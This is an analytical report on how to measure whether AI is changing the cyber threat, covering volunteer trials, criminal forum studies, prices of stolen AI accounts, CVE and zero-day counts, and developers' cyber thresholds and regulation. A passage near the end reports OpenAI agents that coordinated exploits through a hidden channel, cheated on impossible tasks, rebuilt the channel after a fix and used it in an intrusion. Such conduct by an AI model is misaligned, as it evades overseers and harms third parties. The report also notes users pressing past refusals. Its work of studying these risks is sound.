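Trials are slow and need many suitable people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in which researchers invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable teams. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that ethical review, experiments and analysis can take weeks to months, during which the models change.

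Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running new trials mainly as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is worrying. This would save a lot of time, but there are too few cyber trials to make reliable predictions, and the existing ones used different tasks and scoring.

Researchers also can't ask volunteers to attack real organisations, so they use practice networks and hope that the results carry over. The volunteers aren't criminals, don't risk arrest and don't have months to persist. Safeguards complicate the design too. Half of the RAND participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. The biology trial used models without their safety classifiers.

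A fair control group is also becoming harder to find. In Yu and colleagues' survey, 95% of respondents had used AI for penetration testing in the past year, though the survey probably attracted people interested in AI. If most testers now rely on AI, those assigned to work without it may perform worse than they did before they started using it. A trial would then overstate how much AI had added to their original abilities.

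### What forum members say

Hughes and colleagues searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels and selected 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that contained AI-related words. They read about 3,200 of the threads closely and later added data up to July 2026. The thread count overstates how much members discussed AI, because the search terms included common words such as "model" and "prompt". A language model classified only 2.7% of the threads as about AI-assisted coding, and about a fifth of those were irrelevant.

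Members mostly used ordinary commercial AI products for routine programming, often in lawful jobs or hobbies. Skilled programmers said AI saved them time. Beginners complained that they couldn't get useful results, and more experienced members told them they needed to understand the code to correct it. Hughes and colleagues found no credible accounts of members using AI to find new vulnerabilities or substantially improve malware.

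AI had made more difference to businesses that already relied on automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. Even in those businesses, people had to edit the output and manage the accounts. From January 2026, members widely adopted Claude for coding, but only those who were already skilled used it effectively. Many announced that they had finished a project with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

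Other studies of forums have similar findings. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette studied 160 threads and found many attempts to adapt mainstream models but little success with custom-made criminal ones, according to Hughes and colleagues. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) examines a fraud community on the dark web and finds AI concentrated in discussions of tools and techniques. The stages in which fraudsters carry out the crime and extract the money had only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000. AI may be of little use at those stages, or people making money from it may not explain how.

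Accounts of what sellers offer sound more alarming, but an advertisement shows only that a seller expects to find buyers. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group said the market for illicit AI tools had matured and was lowering the barrier for less sophisticated attackers. Rapid7, a security company, describes many of these services as short-lived, deceptive or public models sold at inflated prices, though it considers the demand real. Google Threat Intelligence Group also found that one service sold as an independent criminal model relied on commercial ones.

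Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were greatly improving members' attacks, sellers would be offering tools and guides based on it. This is a good argument about low-level crime, where people advertise almost anything that works, but a weaker one about the most successful criminals, who may prefer not to create competitors.

### What a doubled price can reveal

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported growing underground demand for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials. Morris reports in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that marketplace prices had more than doubled during the year. SecurityBrief US adds that these were average prices and that the accounts included Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin.

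The increase shows that buyers value these accounts, which would be surprising if criminals found AI useless. But a price can double because demand rises or because supply falls. Suppose the quantity offered is A·p and the quantity wanted is B/p, where p is the price. The market balances when p² = B/A, so the price doubles if demand (B) quadruples, which also doubles sales, or if supply (A) falls to a quarter, which halves them. The price alone therefore can't distinguish rising demand from falling supply, but sales figures would help.

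AI companies can make usable stolen logins scarce by closing accounts or making logins expire sooner. Okta, a company that manages online identities, counted logins in a collection of stolen data released in August 2026. Of the 561 Anthropic logins, 164 (29%) had not expired, compared with 94% of Google's. Google's figure covers all its services, not just AI, but the difference shows how much the supply of usable logins can depend on a company's own rules.

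The average price can also rise when no individual price does. If basic accounts cost $10 and premium ones $50, and the premium share of listings grows from 10% to 50%, the average rises from $14 to $30. Something like this may have happened in 2026, as companies introduced more powerful models and coding agents.

The buyers are not all attackers, either. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Okta considers it highly probable that users in China are getting around regional restrictions on American models, and many of them may simply want a chatbot or a coding assistant. Sellers cater to ordinary customers, and Gizmodo describes listings that offer round-the-clock support and money-back guarantees. Buyers had reason to want a guarantee, since Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in fake offers of Claude access after January 2026.

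### Can these studies keep up?

Adoption studies can go out of date within months. RAND's participants used chatbots from 2025, and agents have since solved every challenge that the participants failed. Hughes and colleagues' data ends in July 2026, two months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It also ends before the start of the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November. Hughes and colleagues' advice to policymakers, "don't panic", was reasonable given their evidence, but that evidence can't rule out a change in the autumn.

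Some of their findings should last longer than others. A complaint that a model writes bad code may be obsolete after the next release. Criminals' need to launder money, find customers and avoid being cheated doesn't depend on which model they use, so it will probably continue to limit them. In the forum study, which covered several generations of models, skilled users also kept their advantage even after members widely adopted Claude.

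Hughes and colleagues defend forum research by arguing that laboratory experiments are a poor guide to adoption and that security companies have incentives to present small experiments as major trends. Both points are fair, but there are other ways to observe adoption. AI companies can see what customers do with their models, and Talos has studied attackers' saved conversations with coding tools. These records show actual use rather than just what people say about it in forum posts. Forums have the advantage of including people who tried AI and went back to their old scripts, and people who never saw a reason to try it.

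State groups are the largest gap in these studies, because they have little reason to discuss their work on public forums or buy tools there. CREST recommends adding intelligence-led assessments of how malicious actors operate, which could cover state groups but would be hard for outsiders to check. AI companies may also see only part of what state groups do. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects an allegedly China-linked group of running open models inside hacked cloud systems, where no model provider can read its prompts.

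## Statistics on software flaws and attacks

Several organisations publish running counts of software flaws and of the flaws that attackers exploit. If AI has sharply increased the threat, the change should eventually appear in these counts. They are more current than forum studies or trials with volunteers, but they don't record whether the attackers used AI.

### Many more flaws, somewhat more attacks

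The number of flaws that people find and publish has changed the most. Each published flaw normally gets an identifier in an international scheme called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 identifiers for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the year's flaws with AI's help.

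That belief is a judgement rather than a count. VulnCheck can credit only 442 of the year's flaws to Anthropic, for example, or about 0.5%. Some of the growth is also administrative, because more organisations can now issue identifiers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard. But that can't easily explain the rise at Microsoft, which published about 100 flaws a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October (Dontje, 2026, *There's only so much code*). AI is the most likely reason for a tenfold rise at one company within months.

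The number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown much more slowly. These are monthly averages, calculated from each organisation's totals:

| Count | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published flaws (CVE.ICU) | 4,013 | 9,400, to mid-November | +134% |
| Exploited flaws (VulnCheck) | 74 | 83, to June | +12% |
| Exploited flaws (Google) | 11 | 18, to August | +67% |

VulnCheck's 2025 figure is based on the 884 flaws for which it found the first evidence of exploitation that year. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, *Google*, 2026). The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a third list, and KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports 324 additions to it by 27 November 2026, 45% more than the 224 in 2025. All three lists grew, but estimates of growth range from 12% to 67%, partly because they cover different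 months and kinds of evidence.

According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck says attackers exploit a steady 1.4% or so of flaws. With the total doubled, a steady share would mean twice as many exploited flaws. If the share had held until mid-November, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 flaws, compared with VulnCheck's 884 in 2025. This probably didn't happen, because Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues, including VulnCheck's, had only 674 exploited flaws for the first eight months. The 1.4% figure may date from the first half of the year.

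*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) divides the number of flaws that VulnCheck newly identified as exploited in a period by the number of flaws published in that period. The exploited flaws can be of any age, so the result isn't really a share of the published flaws. The percentage fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. For 2025, the same method gives about 1.8%, but attackers exploited only 422 of the flaws published that year, or about 1%, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*.

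Either percentage will fall if researchers publish thousands of minor flaws that no attacker wants, even if the number of attacks stays the same. Microsoft's releases may be an example. Attackers had already exploited three of the 975 flaws in September's release and one of the 1,415 in October's, as Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Talos expects the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has worked through the old code. The curve would then have an inflection point in the mathematical sense, but growth would slow after it.

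Counts of public exploits are even less useful. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August, already 87% of their total for 2025. The most common reason they rejected an entry on the code-sharing site GitHub was that it contained no exploit code. The hundreds of mostly broken exploits that followed the two PHP fixes in October would raise such a count but give attackers little they could use.

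### Are attackers getting faster?

The evidence on whether attackers are exploiting flaws faster is mixed. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%.

The median delay between a flaw's publication and its exploitation can fall without any attacker getting faster, because a surge in publication raises the share of exploited flaws that are new. Suppose attackers exploit four in every 1,000 flaws in the year of publication and another four in the year after. If researchers publish 40,000 flaws every year, attackers exploit 160 new flaws and 160 from the year before. If publication then doubles to 80,000, they exploit 320 new flaws and 160 old ones in that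 year. New flaws now make up two thirds of the total instead of half, so the median delay drops.

A better method is to follow flaws from their publication and count those exploited within a fixed time. Garrity also did this, and found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws from the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, close to the figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). There was therefore no sign of acceleration by June, though the 2026 figure may still rise because evidence of an attack often surfaces months later.

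These figures also end before the large increases of the summer and autumn. A median of 80 days is a poor guide to the flaws that most attract attackers. Greig describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that one group of attackers exploited within four days of its disclosure and five more groups exploited within seven. If AI shortens the delay for a few dozen such flaws, the median for several hundred may barely change.

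### Twenty-two zero-days in August

According to Otto, Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and a monthly average of eight in 2025. The figures come from the Google report that described exploit_agent.

One way to judge this is to ask how often chance alone would produce such a month. If zero-days turn up independently at an average rate of λ a month, the number in any one month follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k is

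P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

With λ = 11, the probability of a monthly count of 22 or more is 0.23%, or about one month in 440. With the 2025 average of eight, it is about one in 30,000. August's count therefore looks far too high to be a coincidence, although several of the assumptions in the calculation favour that conclusion.

August was singled out because it was high, so the relevant figure is the 1.8% chance that at least one of eight months reaches 22, not the 0.23% chance for a single month. Somebody looking for a shift could also have picked a different series, such as CISA's list or Microsoft's releases. With twelve months of data from each of five independent series, all equally likely to produce such an extreme, the chance of at least one month this extreme is about 13%.

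Zero-days also aren't discovered independently of one another. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of 2025, describes attacks that combined three or more flaws, each of which added to the count. Suppose, for simplicity, that zero-days always came in pairs. A month with 22 of them would then need only 11 separate discoveries, against an average of 5.5. The chance of that is 2.5%, eleven times the earlier figure, and the chance of at least one such month in eight months would be nearly one in five.

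Charrier and colleagues counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. If the monthly average of 11 covers January to July, Google had counted 99 by the end of August 2026, compared with 60 at the 2025 rate. Even if zero-days came in pairs, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. So the number of zero-days that Google knows about has almost certainly risen for some reason other than chance.

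Other counts don't clearly show the rise that Google's does. VulnCheck's closest equivalent is the number of flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication. Its percentages imply that this number fell slightly, from about 128 per half-year in 2025 to 116 in the first half of 2026, while Google's count was rising. For August, Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) lists 73 high-impact flaws that attackers were exploiting or had the means to exploit, 14% fewer than in July. Half of the 70 flaws it names have identifiers from before 2026, and one dates from 2010. The list measures something different from Google's count, but a general surge in attacks would probably have affected both.

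Google's own reports are also hard to reconcile. Greig reports that in September Google attributed the year's increase in exploited flaws to attackers' quick use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". But 99 zero-days would be 70% of the 141 exploited flaws Google had counted by then, and the 90 in 2025 were 71% of that year's total. On those figures, zero-days grew about as fast as other exploited flaws. The two reports may use different rules, or Google may have learned of more August cases by November.

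More zero-days do not necessarily mean more victims, because attackers may use one flaw against a single dissident's phone or against thousands of companies. Of the 90 zero-days in 2025, Google linked nine to groups seeking money, and only two were reportedly used in ransomware attacks. Counts of ransomware victims would measure harm more directly, but they rely heavily on the websites where criminals name their victims. Those sites often leave out victims who pay quickly, and criminals can invent entries.

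### Did AI cause the increase?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) says AI is "measurably changing" how fast people find and exploit flaws. The pace can be measured, but AI's share of the change is mostly inferred. At least four other factors could raise the number of flaws found and exploited.

The simplest explanation is better detection. Google can count only the attacks that somebody notices, and Charrier and colleagues suspect that they miss many on devices such as routers, which often can't run security software. Suppose attackers exploited 40 zero-days a month in 2025 and investigators noticed 20% of them, which gives the average of eight. If the number of attacks stayed the same, investigators would have to notice 28% to reach 11 and 55% to reach 22. Better detection could easily explain the increase early in 2026,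 but the share of attacks noticed would have to nearly triple to explain August.

Changes in reporting can have similar effects. Garrity traces much of the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to three companies that began assigning many more identifiers to flaws in WordPress plugins, small add-ons for websites. One of the companies, Patchstack, was the first to report exploitation of 70 of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026.

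Defenders may also have become slower. The median time to fix a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, according to Tenable (2026). Even if attackers hadn't changed, they would have about a third more time to exploit a typical flaw. In the same study, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, more than with any other method.

Defenders' own use of AI is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. For example, a research company's AI agent found the BeyondTrust flaw, and attackers exploited it only after its disclosure. AI contributed to those attacks even if none of the attackers used it. Defenders' AI could also increase the use of zero-days, because an attacker who has been saving a secret flaw may use it before somebody's AI finds it and the maker fixes it. This is speculation, but it would cause a sudden rise in zero-day attacks without any improvement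 in attackers' abilities, probably followed by a fall as their stocks of flaws ran out.

Garrity tried to separate AI's contribution by checking 1,061 flaws that researchers had credited to AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 2.2%. A more important limitation is that the sample includes only flaws that defenders found and disclosed, since attackers don't publicly report the ones they find with AI. The comparison can therefore show whether AI-found flaws are unusually attractive to attackers, but not how much AI helps attackers find or exploit flaws.

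### What a convincing test would need

A better test would choose the measure before seeing the result. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication would be a reasonable choice, because a surge in publication doesn't distort it the way it distorts the median. The analysts would also have to fix the list of sources and the rules for counting chained flaws. Google's counts can change as it discovers past incidents, so the analysts should wait the same length of time after each month, perhaps six months, before comparing it with others.

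The baseline should cover several years so that analysts can extend the earlier trend and check whether the new figures exceed the projection by more than its usual error.

Several months of data would reveal smaller changes than a single month can. If zero-days average 11 a month and come in pairs, a single month has to be about 85% above average to stand out, using two standard deviations as the cut-off. A three-month total has to be about 49% above average, and a six-month total about 35%. But a test that needs six months of data and another six for late reports would confirm a shift about a year after it began.

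Separating AI's effect from other causes is the hardest part, and would require a comparison group. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to work backwards from published fixes, as exploit_agent does. If so, attacks should speed up most for products whose fixes anyone can examine. Suppose exploited flaws in those products rise from 10 to 20 a month, while those in comparable products whose fixes are hard to examine rise from 10 to 14. The first group's count is then about 43% higher than if it had grown at the second group's rate (20/14). General improvements in detection should affect both groups and cancel out, but the effect of defenders' AI might not, because it also works best on code that anyone can examine.

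The timing of model releases could help with that problem. Vetted organisations got Anthropic's Mythos 5 months before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model that matches it on some tests. If defenders' discoveries are causing the extra attacks, the increase should follow the restricted releases. If attackers' own use of AI is the cause, attacks should increase again after the open releases. Kimi came out after the August peak, so it can't have caused that peak, but the figures for early 2027 will be more informative.

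## How evaluators set thresholds and watch for a shift

Confirming from attack statistics that AI has changed the threat could take a year. AI companies and governments want to act sooner, so they rely mostly on thresholds, which are levels of capability or observed harm set in advance and tied to a stated response. To set a threshold, an evaluator has to decide which attackers matter and how certain it must be before acting.

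### Gates and ladders

CSIS uses the terms "gate" and "ladder" to describe when an attack becomes possible. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A ladder is whatever the actor can use to reach that point, such as expertise, money, infrastructure and access. Most attackers already have some of these resources, and AI may add to them by writing code, fixing errors or working faster. A gate's height represents how hard the harm is to cause, not how severe it is, so a disastrous attack on a badly protected hospital may have a low gate.

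Suppose that breaking into a certain kind of company takes a capability level of eight, and a new model raises an attacker's level by two. An intelligence agency at level nine could already get in, so the model changes nothing for it. A criminal group at level six can now get in, while a beginner at level two still falls far short.

Steady progress in AI models can also make many attackers capable of a given attack at once. Suppose the attack requires capability level eight, and 5 groups are at level seven, 50 at level six and 500 at level five. A model that raises every group by one level makes 5 groups capable of the attack, while a model that raises them by two levels makes 55 capable, and one that raises them by three makes 555 capable. Nobody has counted real attackers this way, but it is plausible that there are fewer groups at each higher level, because skilled attackers are rarer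 than unskilled ones.

The picture is too simple in one respect because the rungs aren't interchangeable. An attacker who can't stay hidden gains little from a model that writes exploits even faster. CSIS therefore wants a dangerous-capability test to identify the harm, the actor and the bottleneck that AI weakens. The test should also measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, record which human interventions and physical limits remain, and determine whether the same capability helps defenders. Few published tests do all of this. For example, AISI's hardest practice network gave good figures for speed and reliability, but it had no active defenders, so it couldn't measure concealment.

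### What three companies have written

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) concedes that setting and evaluating thresholds for them "can be challenging". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have handled the difficulty in quite different ways:

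| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber threshold | High and Critical levels | One "critical capability level" | None in its main policy, tiers in a separate compliance document |
| Tests | Hacking puzzles, exploit benchmarks, expert assessment | "Early warning evaluations" and expert assessment | Exploit benchmarks and tests on real software |
| Who decides | A group of company leaders recommends safeguards | An unnamed "governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
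| Models treated as crossing | GPT-5.6 Sol at High, Astra possibly at Critical | The framework names none | Mythos models, outside the main policy's thresholds |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches the High level until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The rule for Critical models covers accidents during internal testing, like the one at Hugging Face.

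A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if, given only a general goal, it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish. *exploit_agent*, the automated system that Google found in November, does neither, because it relies on published fixes and unpatched websites.

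Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI decided in December 2025 to plan as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI later rated GPT-5.6 Sol at that level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra, a conclusion OpenAI had reached only the night before.

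OpenAI couldn't be sure partly because the threshold's wording leaves a lot to judgement, even though it describes specific tasks. Astra went on to break into a browser and the core of an operating system in OpenAI's tests, while Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Two successes aren't "many", but the definition doesn't specify how many would be enough or which systems count as critical.

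Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its threshold on harm instead. A model crosses it if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This is closer to what people care about but much harder to test, because expected harm depends on how many people would attack and how much damage they would do. The threshold doesn't specify an actor either, although Google's threshold for chemical and biological weapons refers to actors with low to medium resources.

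Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. That baseline gets less realistic every year, because an attacker who doesn't use Google's newest model can use several others instead.

Anthropic's best-known safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds, and none of them concerns cyberattacks. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that might sabotage their developers, and one covers automated research. Anthropic still imposed one of the strictest responses to hacking ability so far when it limited the first Mythos-class model to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. When it later launched Fable 5, it said Mythos-class models had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks".

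Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Because of the missing category, evidence about cyber risk changed the rating for misalignment risk instead.

### How early an alarm has to sound

A company that tests its models only occasionally needs a warning before a model reaches the critical level, because the next model may already be past it. Google therefore sets "alert thresholds" below its critical level. When a model reaches one, the company investigates how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response.

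The right distance between the alarm and the threshold depends on how fast models improve. If capability doubles every d months and the company tests every T months, a model can improve by a factof 2^(T/d) between tests. At AISI's estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, a model tested every six months can improve 2.4-fold between tests. If the threshold were tasks that take an expert 20 hours, the alarm should sound when models can do tasks that take about 8 hours. At AISI's older estimate of eight months per doubling, an alarm at 12 hours would have been early enough.

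An alert set below the threshold gives early warning only if progress is smooth, and it often isn't. OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a set of hacking puzzles between August and November 2025. With an alert at 50% and a threshold at 75%, the August model would not have triggered the alert, and the November model would already have passed the threshold. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardest network on every attempt, though its predecessor had never solved it.

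Anthropic used to require a fixed margin of this kind, based on a sixfold increase in training scale. It dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation couldn't support confident predictions of the right margin. Acknowledging this was honest, but dropping the figure removed one of the few numbers an outsider could have checked.

Google's framework has a different weakness. If a model triggers an alert but the company decides it is still far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold. Sometimes this will be right, since an alert that every model triggers is useless. But a company under commercial pressure could easily move the threshold too often, and the framework doesn't require Google to publish each change.

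### Duties in Europe and California

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists cyber offence among four risks that developers of the most capable models have to assess. Developers define tiers of risk by what a model can do, describe the safeguards each tier requires, and report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows this structure, with tiers for cyber offence, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

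California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to Anthropic, which endorsed the law while it was still a bill, developers must also publish a risk summary before releasing a powerful new model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, protect whistleblowers, and pay penalties if they break the commitments in their frameworks. They must also give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

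Anthropic's cyber threshold is now in its compliance framework, which the company wrote for SB 53 and also uses for the EU code. The framework covers cyber offence and has capability tiers. Anthropic keeps it separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it reserves for the catastrophic risks it considers most important.

Neither set of rules defines the capability level at which a company must act. California requires companies to explain how they assess the risk but lets them choose the standard. A company that faces penalties for breaking its own commitments has a reason to word them vaguely. It would be much easier to show that a company had broken a promise to act when a model succeeds on half of a named set of tasks than to show that it had misjudged "severe scale".

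### Case-by-case decisions in Washington

The US government went further in 2026, although it has published no threshold. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their most advanced models. The order said it didn't authorise mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes what followed.

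On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign and had to withdraw the models from everyone.

At the government's request, OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a wider launch. The Center for American Progress argues that the controls on Anthropic made later requests hard to refuse, so the system is voluntary in name only. That seems to describe the effect correctly, whatever the administration intended. The center is a critic of the administration, but it says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

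The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, says it is unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two aren't independent.) Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, AISI, which is British and has run many of the most informative tests, could lose access to those models. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing for information.

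Axios' *AI+ Government* called the approach a "shadow AI policy" in June because it shapes the industry without spelling out any rules. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Keeping the details of the tests secret may be justified, since they could help attackers or let companies train their models to pass. It is harder to justify hiding the level that triggers a response, because companies then can't prepare safeguards in advance, and nobody outside government can tell whether two companies got the same treatment.

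### What Moonshot's filter achieved

Developers can also respond to a capability by trying to remove it. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

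The size of the filter's effect depends on how one measures it. The filter doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still gained 48 points on its predecessor, or 83% of the 57.5 points it would have gained without the filter. An attacker who can retry may hardly notice the difference, since two independent attempts, each with an 81% chance of success, would succeed at least once 96% of the time.

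This is probably because hacking ability comes mostly from general programming skill, which Moonshot didn't want to remove. The result also fits AISI's finding that the released model matched Claude Mythos 5 on three practice networks. But this is only one score on one test, and the filter may have had a larger effect on knowledge the test didn't cover, or on beginners who depend on the model to know what to do next.

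Moonshot had a particular reason to try, because it was going to publish the model's weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A filter applied before release is therefore one of the few responses available.

Governments don't have many more options. Khawam thinks export controls can still work if they apply at the right points in the supply chain. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. American law would also have limited reach over a company in China.

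Open models also weaken the thresholds for closed ones. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may take into account that other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. This makes sense for a single release, since restricting one model does little good if attackers can use another. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. Anthropic uses a version of this argument to explain why it stopped promising to meet its full safety standard regardless of what competitors do. Its board and the trust that oversees the company must now approve any decision that relies heavily on such a comparison.

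Safeguards on closed models may therefore mostly give defenders time. A restricted release lets them find and fix flaws in the few months before open models catch up. Those months could be very valuable if defenders use them, but installing patches takes up a good part of that time.

### Indicators for the three candidates

No single threshold covers all three of the developments that CREST listed as possible inflection points. Several kinds of published evidence bear on each, and they give warning at different times:

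| Candidate | Indicator | How early it signals | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI that writes malware by itself | Tests of exploit-writing | Months before wide use | They don't test a complete malicious program |
| AI that writes malware by itself | Samples that AI appears to have written | Sometimes before an attack | Analysts mostly recognise careless authors' work |
| AI that writes malware by itself | AI-written malware on victims' computers | After attacks begin | Security products miss what they can't recognise |
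| Malicious agent teams | Teams against single agents on equal budgets | Possibly months before use | The tasks are small and the team may just try more often |
| Malicious agent teams | AI companies' records of their own models | During an operation, or before | They don't cover open models that attackers run themselves |
| Malicious agent teams | Investigations of intrusions | Weeks or months afterwards | Quiet operations escape notice |
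| Advanced programming tools | Time horizons on software and cyber tasks | Months before use, or longer | The same skill helps defenders |
| Advanced programming tools | Criminal demand for agents and AI accounts | Around the time attackers adopt them | Prices also rise when supply falls |
| Advanced programming tools | Flaws exploited within 31 days | About six months afterwards | Better detection or defenders' AI could cause the same rise |

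The most useful early indicator of AI that writes malware by itself would be a test of whether a model can produce a complete program that survives on a defended computer. A developer could run this test in isolation and publish only the success rate and the amount of human direction involved. The amount of direction matters because an expert directed the AI that wrote VoidLink. Similar toolkits from people who couldn't have designed them would be a much stronger sign of a shift than another large program by a professional.

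Telemetry from victims' computers would show whether such malware does harm, but it can arrive late, as Unit 42's did. A company could shorten the delay by publishing the same count every quarter, with a count of ordinary malware for comparison.

AI companies may be the first to see the change in agent teams. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents had used shared systems to coordinate exploits and cheat on impossible tasks. OpenAI noticed after an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt their channel, and they later used it during the intrusion. This was a clear early warning, but it came from internal records that no outside evaluator could see at the time.

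Those agents had no malicious operator, so the episode can't show whether criminals benefit from using teams of agents. The best evidence would come from comparing attackers who use one agent with attackers who use several, where their models and targets are similar. Investigators have described too few cases to make that comparison.

Advanced programming tools are already in use, so the indicators for this candidate can only show a change of pace. These indicators are more useful as early signs of the other two candidate inflection points. If time horizons suddenly lengthened, better AI-written malware would probably follow some months later. If time horizons stopped growing, a rise in attacks would more likely come from cheaper tools and wider adoption than from new abilities.

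### False alarms and late alarms

An evaluator has to choose how sure to be before acting. Suppose the model has crossed the threshold with probability p, and safeguards costing C would prevent a loss of L if it has. Acting is worthwhile on average when pL > C, or p > C/L. If the loss would be 20 times the cost, the company should act at any probability above 5%, even though most alarms at that level will be false.

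OpenAI followed this logic when it decided to act because it couldn't rule out the Critical level. That was sensible, since a company that waited for proof would probably get it only after an attack. "Cannot rule out" therefore doesn't mean "has reached", though headlines are likely to treat it that way.

False alarms still cause problems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The Hugging Face intrusion was part of the reason, so the threshold doesn't account for all of the delay. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's filters will continue to block some of its users' harmless security work because the company chose a wide safety margin.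 Officials may also stop listening if alarms are too frequent, as Meisel warned about talk of inflection points.

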